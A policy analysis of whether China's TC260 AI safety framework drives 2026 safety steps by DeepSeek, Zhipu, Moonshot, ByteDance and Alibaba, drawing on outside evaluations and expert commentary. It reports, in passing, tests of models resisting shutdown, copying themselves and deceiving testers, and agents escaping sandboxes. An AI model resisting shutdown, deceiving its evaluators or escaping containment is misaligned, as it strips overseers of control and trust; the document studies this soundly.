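
| Test | DeepSeek | Alibaba | Zhipu | Moonshot | ByteDance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, February 2026 | None | Two Qwen3 models | GLM-4.7 | Kimi K2 | Seed-OSS, Doubao Seed 1.8 |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | None | None | GLM-5.2, for comparison | Kimi K3 | None |
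| Huang and colleagues, November 2026 | R1, V3.2 | Five Qwen models | GLM-4.7 | Kimi K2.5 | None |
| Concordia AI, November 2026 | V4 Pro, two versions | None | GLM-5.3, for comparison | Kimi K3, for comparison | None |

DeepSeek looks worst on shutdown partly because it paid someone to test for it. That test did not include Alibaba's or ByteDance's models, which might do better or worse.

A score applies to one version of a model under one set of conditions, and the same score can have different causes. V4 Pro's limited ability to copy itself may have nothing to do with safety work, since a less capable model will fail at dangerous tasks as well as useful ones. A model can also score poorly whether its developer worked hard on safety or did no safety work at all. If the weights are open, the model in use may be a version that a customer has retrained.

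The Future of Life Institute's index grades companies rather than individual models, largely on public information, as Axios notes, so a customer can't use it to judge whether GLM or Qwen is more likely to ignore an order to stop.

Some test results do show something about developers' practices. V4 Pro improved between its two versions, so DeepSeek must have changed something that affects safety, though the results don't show why. Outside testers can also check a company's own figures. Zhipu reported 24.4% for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench and the two governments measured 24%, which is a good reason to trust Zhipu's other hacking scores.

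The most telling evidence about DeepSeek is that it commissioned the assessment. Chinese standards allow developers to hire outside assessors, as The Straits Times notes, but no rule made DeepSeek pay for a test of shutdown resistance and agree in advance that it couldn't block the result. That is a real change for a company that had published almost nothing on frontier risks by June. It is less clear whether the test affected what DeepSeek released. The report came out on 26 November, more than three months after 13 August, the date the model's label seems to refer to. The testers may have shared results privately before the report came out, but DeepSeek is not known to have delayed or changed a model because of them.

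## Whether the Framework explains what the developers do

Several steps that the developers took in the second half of 2026 resemble advice in the Framework, and a reader could easily conclude that the Framework caused them. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. TC260 writes the Framework mainly for readers in China.
2. Items in the Framework turn into standards quickly.
3. Those standards reach loss of control.
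4. Developers act because of the standards, or because they expect them.

A company may follow advice before it becomes compulsory. For example, a developer that expects a binding rule on agents in 2028 has a reason to start limiting its agents' permissions in 2026. A slow or patchy standards programme would therefore weaken but not refute the argument that the Framework explains what developers do. Evidence that they had other reasons would weaken it more.

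### A roadmap at home or diplomacy abroad

According to Sheehan and Singer, the Framework is primarily Chinese diplomacy if TC260 writes mainly for foreigners, but if it writes for a domestic audience, the text more probably reflects what Chinese officials think about the risks and which standards they will write next.

Considerable evidence supports the diplomatic reading. TC260 wrote in the introduction to version 1.0 that it wanted to promote consensus on AI safety, and it named governments and international organisations before companies. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025) presented version 2.0 to English readers of a state newspaper much as its headline suggests. The release notice for version 3.0, carried by 新华网, again traced the earlier versions to China's Global AI Governance Initiative. Version 3.0 also prints the Chinese and English texts in one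 volume, with more than 80 pages in English.

Beijing has something to gain from talking about AI safety abroad. In ChinaTalk's May 2026 podcast transcript *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Julian Gewirtz, who handled China policy on the US National Security Council, said China was at first unreceptive to the subject in the Biden-era talks. He said it then realised that the world was looking to the United States and China for leadership, and that it could join in without giving up much.

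Sheehan and Singer still conclude that the Framework serves mainly domestic purposes. Besides the choice of Cybersecurity Week over the United Nations and the standards that followed 1.0, they note that the text does little to prepare any specific international agreement. They think China is leading by example abroad, with a detailed "Chinese approach" that other countries can copy. The contents of 3.0 support their view. TC260 spends nine pages on guidelines for the people who develop, deploy, operate and use AI systems, and another nine on managing agents, with more detail on tool permissions and agents' memory than a document written for diplomats would need.

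The strongest evidence against the domestic reading is the Framework's principle on loss of control. Sheehan and Singer were judging version 2.0. In version 3.0, TC260 rewrote that principle largely in the words of Xi's speech to an international conference and added a call for international consensus. The document as a whole may therefore be a domestic roadmap, with this principle as the part most aimed at diplomacy. The entry on models that deceive their testers fits the domestic reading better, since it is technical and describes a defect that Chinese engineers would have to fix.

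Even if the Framework is meant for a domestic audience, developers may not be its main readers. Sheehan and Singer describe it as a roadmap for the wider bureaucracy, including standards bodies and ministries. According to Geopolitechs, the CAC uses the yearly update to keep its influence while it issues few binding rules, which would make the Framework more a bid for authority than an instruction to companies.

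### Standards that came before the text

The evidence that the Framework led quickly to action is that labelling became compulsory within a year of version 1.0, and that TC260 began the standards map within months, and the grading project within days, of the relevant version. But the labelling rules were already being prepared when TC260 published 1.0, and the dates for agents raise the same problem.

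TC260 issued security guidelines for organisations that deploy and use agents on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines* (2026). Later that month, the Standardization Administration approved a project to write a mandatory standard on agents. The Framework's long appendix on agents did not appear until September. The rush to install OpenClaw in early 2026 is a simpler explanation for this burst of work than the Framework, though a defender of the Framework could reply that TC260's map included agent safety in January 2025, and that the map was a plan for carrying out version 1.0.

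It seems more likely that the CAC's priorities produce both the Framework and the standards. When the regulator decides a subject is urgent, the subject appears in the next standards project and in the next September's edition of the Framework, and either may come first. If so, the Framework does not cause the standards, but developers could still use it as a good guide to coming ones. This is roughly what Wen Yuheng meant when he called 3.0 a benchmark.

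Binding rules can also come from elsewhere. On 31 July 2026 a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission said the commission would speed up the legislative process for an AI law, according to *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly industry digest. If such a law covered loss of control, the Framework might deserve little of the credit.

### Where the standards stop

No finished standard yet requires a developer to check whether a model resists shutdown or deceives its testers. The best evidence that future standards will require this is that TC260's map includes a planned loss-of-control standard and that the agent project is concerned with permissions. However, TC260 left its earlier warning about deceptive and self-copying AI out of the 2025 filing standard.

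The drafters may not have decided what version 2.0's new language on misuse and control means for policy. Sheehan told ChinaTalk that he had put the question to people involved in that version. They answered in September 2025 that the subject was on the agenda but that they did not yet know what they thought about it. Standards can hardly give developers clear instructions on a question that their drafters have left open. Sheehan took the later creation of TC260's working group under Zhou Bowen as a sign that the drafters were starting to work it out.

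He also sees a pattern that could lead to rules on loss of control later. He says Chinese regulators first control a technology's political effects, then harness it for the economy, and only then govern its side effects. With AI, the first phase ran from 2021 to 2023 and produced the rules on algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots. The AI companion rules of April 2026 belong to the beginning of the third phase. Gewirtz adds that Beijing left its internet companies mostly alone while they censored what it wanted, then cracked down on the whole sector over financial and social risks. Two technologies are too few to support a firm forecast, but the pattern suggests that today's narrow standards could be broadened.

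Many countries have the same gap between writing standards and controlling systems. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based international organisation, assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators and counted how many had "relatively stable arrangements" for each.

| Indicator | Countries, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | 16 |
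| Identifying and monitoring risks | 16 |
| Safety research and risk modelling | 11 |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | 6 |
| Limiting permissions and controlling deployment | 5 |
| Governing data, supply chains and open-source AI | 5 |

Governments evidently find it easier to set up a standards committee than to limit what a deployed system can do. The counts are based on public information up to 31 August 2026, and the totals do not show where China stands.

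Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh also assess catastrophic risk, by which they mainly mean loss of control over highly autonomous systems, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities. They find that real-world exposure has been limited so far but that the consequences could be severe. Most of the evidence comes from capability tests and expert judgement. They add that nobody has a rigorous scientific guarantee that superintelligence would stay controllable. Their most pressing concerns, however, are crime, false information and failures of critical systems.

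CAICT had given medium-to-low priority to a risk with a similar mix of high severity and low likelihood. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh are more cautious. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, they want developers to test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance, and to be able to take over a system, roll it back or shut it down.

This is more specific than the Framework and doesn't seem to derive from it. The report cites version 3.0 for its classification of risks and its appendix on agents, but for capability thresholds it cites the frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. CAICT staff contributed to the report, as did Alibaba Cloud, the only one of the five developers to do so. The conclusions do not bind contributors, so Alibaba's participation does not commit it to setting thresholds.

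### The order of events

Dates can rule out some explanations, since a cause must come before its effect. The table lists the dates of the four clearest steps by developers alongside those of the Framework. The last column lists other events that had happened by then, which may or may not have been causes.

| Step | Date in 2026 | Position relative to the Framework | Other events by then |
|---|---|---|---|
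| Zhipu holds back the weights of GLM-5.3 | 14 to 28 August | 11 months after 2.0, a month before 3.0 | A jump in the model's hacking scores; the Hugging Face break-in |
| ByteDance's new alignment department becomes public | 13 October | Four weeks after 3.0 | A summer of agents escaping from tests |
| Moonshot announces that it removed hacking data from K3.1 Pro | 24 October | Under six weeks after 3.0 | Foreign criticism of Kimi K3; its sandbox escape |
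| Concordia AI publishes the shutdown test that DeepSeek paid for | 26 November | Ten weeks after 3.0 | DeepSeek's F in the Future of Life Institute's index |

Zhipu's delay cannot be a response to the published text of 3.0. The company might have seen a draft, since TC260 consults industry, but there is no evidence that it did. Version 2.0 had been out for eleven months and warned, in a passage that Sheehan and Singer quote, that open models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models", but it did not advise delaying a release. According to IT之家, Zhipu gave the model's cyber abilities as its reason. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), took the delay as a sign that Chinese developers were managing the risks of open weights in a more sophisticated way.

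The months after version 2.0 are a better test of the Framework's influence than any single date. TC260 added most of its loss-of-control measures in September 2025. If that advice had influenced developers, some of them should have changed how they released models that autumn or winter. Outsiders know of no such case. The closest is Alibaba's tightening of the ROME agent's training, which was prompted by a firewall alert. In 2026, four developers took visible steps within about fifteen weeks of one another. The advice had hardly changed by the time Zhipu acted, but the models had become much better at hacking.

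ByteDance's new department is the strongest evidence that the Framework influences developers. Its remit overlaps with TC260's concerns, and news of it came four weeks after version 3.0 of the Framework. But four weeks is very little time to plan a department, and the subjects it covers are standard for any laboratory that studies frontier risk. ByteDance is not publicly known to have cited the Framework as a reason for creating the department.

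The five developers all received the same advice, so the advice cannot explain why Zhipu delayed a release, Moonshot filtered its data and Alibaba did neither. It could at most explain a rise in caution across all five.

### Rival explanations

*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) collects impressions from the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society, an American research and cultural organisation, found that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation and seldom as a research priority of their own. Loss of control was largely absent from their priorities, though some safety institutions were paying it more attention. Contacts close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information.

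If Graylin is right, an advisory document should have little effect on these laboratories and a binding one a large effect. Sheehan gives a related explanation for how little they test for frontier risks. He says Chinese developers have so many obligations to their government that they don't add voluntary tests, whereas American laboratories historically had few obligations and put their effort into voluntary testing. This helps to explain the missing tests but not Zhipu's delay, which no rule required.

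Paul Triolo, also of the Asia Society, was more hopeful after the same conference. He saw the Shanghai laboratory, universities, standards bodies and developers sharing workshops, and he thinks Chinese discussions of safety are beginning to include loss of control. The two accounts are fairly compatible, because Triolo writes mostly about the organisations that evaluate models and Graylin about the companies that build them. Triolo also found little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory could demand access to a company's model before release. Both relied heavily on conversations with unnamed people, and the conference took place before any of the steps in the table.

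Concern over hacking ability best explains what Zhipu and Moonshot did. Both companies gave it as their reason, it fits the dates, and it accounts for measures aimed at misuse rather than at disobedient models. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* (May 2026) argued that governments usually act on a new technology after a shock, as they did on nuclear accident reporting after Chernobyl, and suggested that Anthropic's Mythos might be such a shock. The same events also influenced version 3.0 of the Framework, whose text boxes describe models breaking out of tests. The Framework and the developers' measures may therefore resemble each other because both were reactions to the events of summer 2026.

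**Foreign testers and customers.** Moonshot changed its next model after British and American testers criticised K3, though it has not publicly linked the change to the criticism. Foreign opinion matters commercially because, as Graylin reports, ordinary text services earn little in China and overseas demand now drives the laboratories' growth. Geopolitechs describes strong resistance to foreign inspection, with some Chinese experts worried that joint evaluations could be used to gather intelligence. That resistance matters less for open-weight models, which a foreign agency can download and test without asking.

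Commercial rivalry pushes developers towards early release, but it also rewards them for looking responsible. On the day it announced GLM-5.3, Zhipu launched OpenVuln, a service that uses the model to scan code for flaws, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). The partner programme therefore both prepared defenders and advertised a product. The model's licence also mixes security with commercial interests. IT之家 reports that an organisation must pass a security review only if it has annual revenue above $10 billion and wants to sell access to the model. Large providers reach the most users, but a criminal group is unlikely to meet either condition.

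Developers may also have wanted to reassure their own government for a reason unrelated to the Framework. Graylin notes that Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported in July that Beijing was considering limits on overseas access to China's most capable models. But laboratory leaders told him they had felt no pressure to close their weights.

Several of Graylin's contacts argued that American chip controls make AI less safe because laboratories short of computing power test their models less thoroughly. These contacts also wanted the controls lifted, so they had an interest in making this argument. Gewirtz points out that Beijing also stops Chinese laboratories from buying Nvidia chips they want. Scarce computing power probably does limit how much the laboratories test for rare failures. But it cannot explain why none of the five has published a threshold at which it would hold back a model,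 because publishing one requires no computing power.
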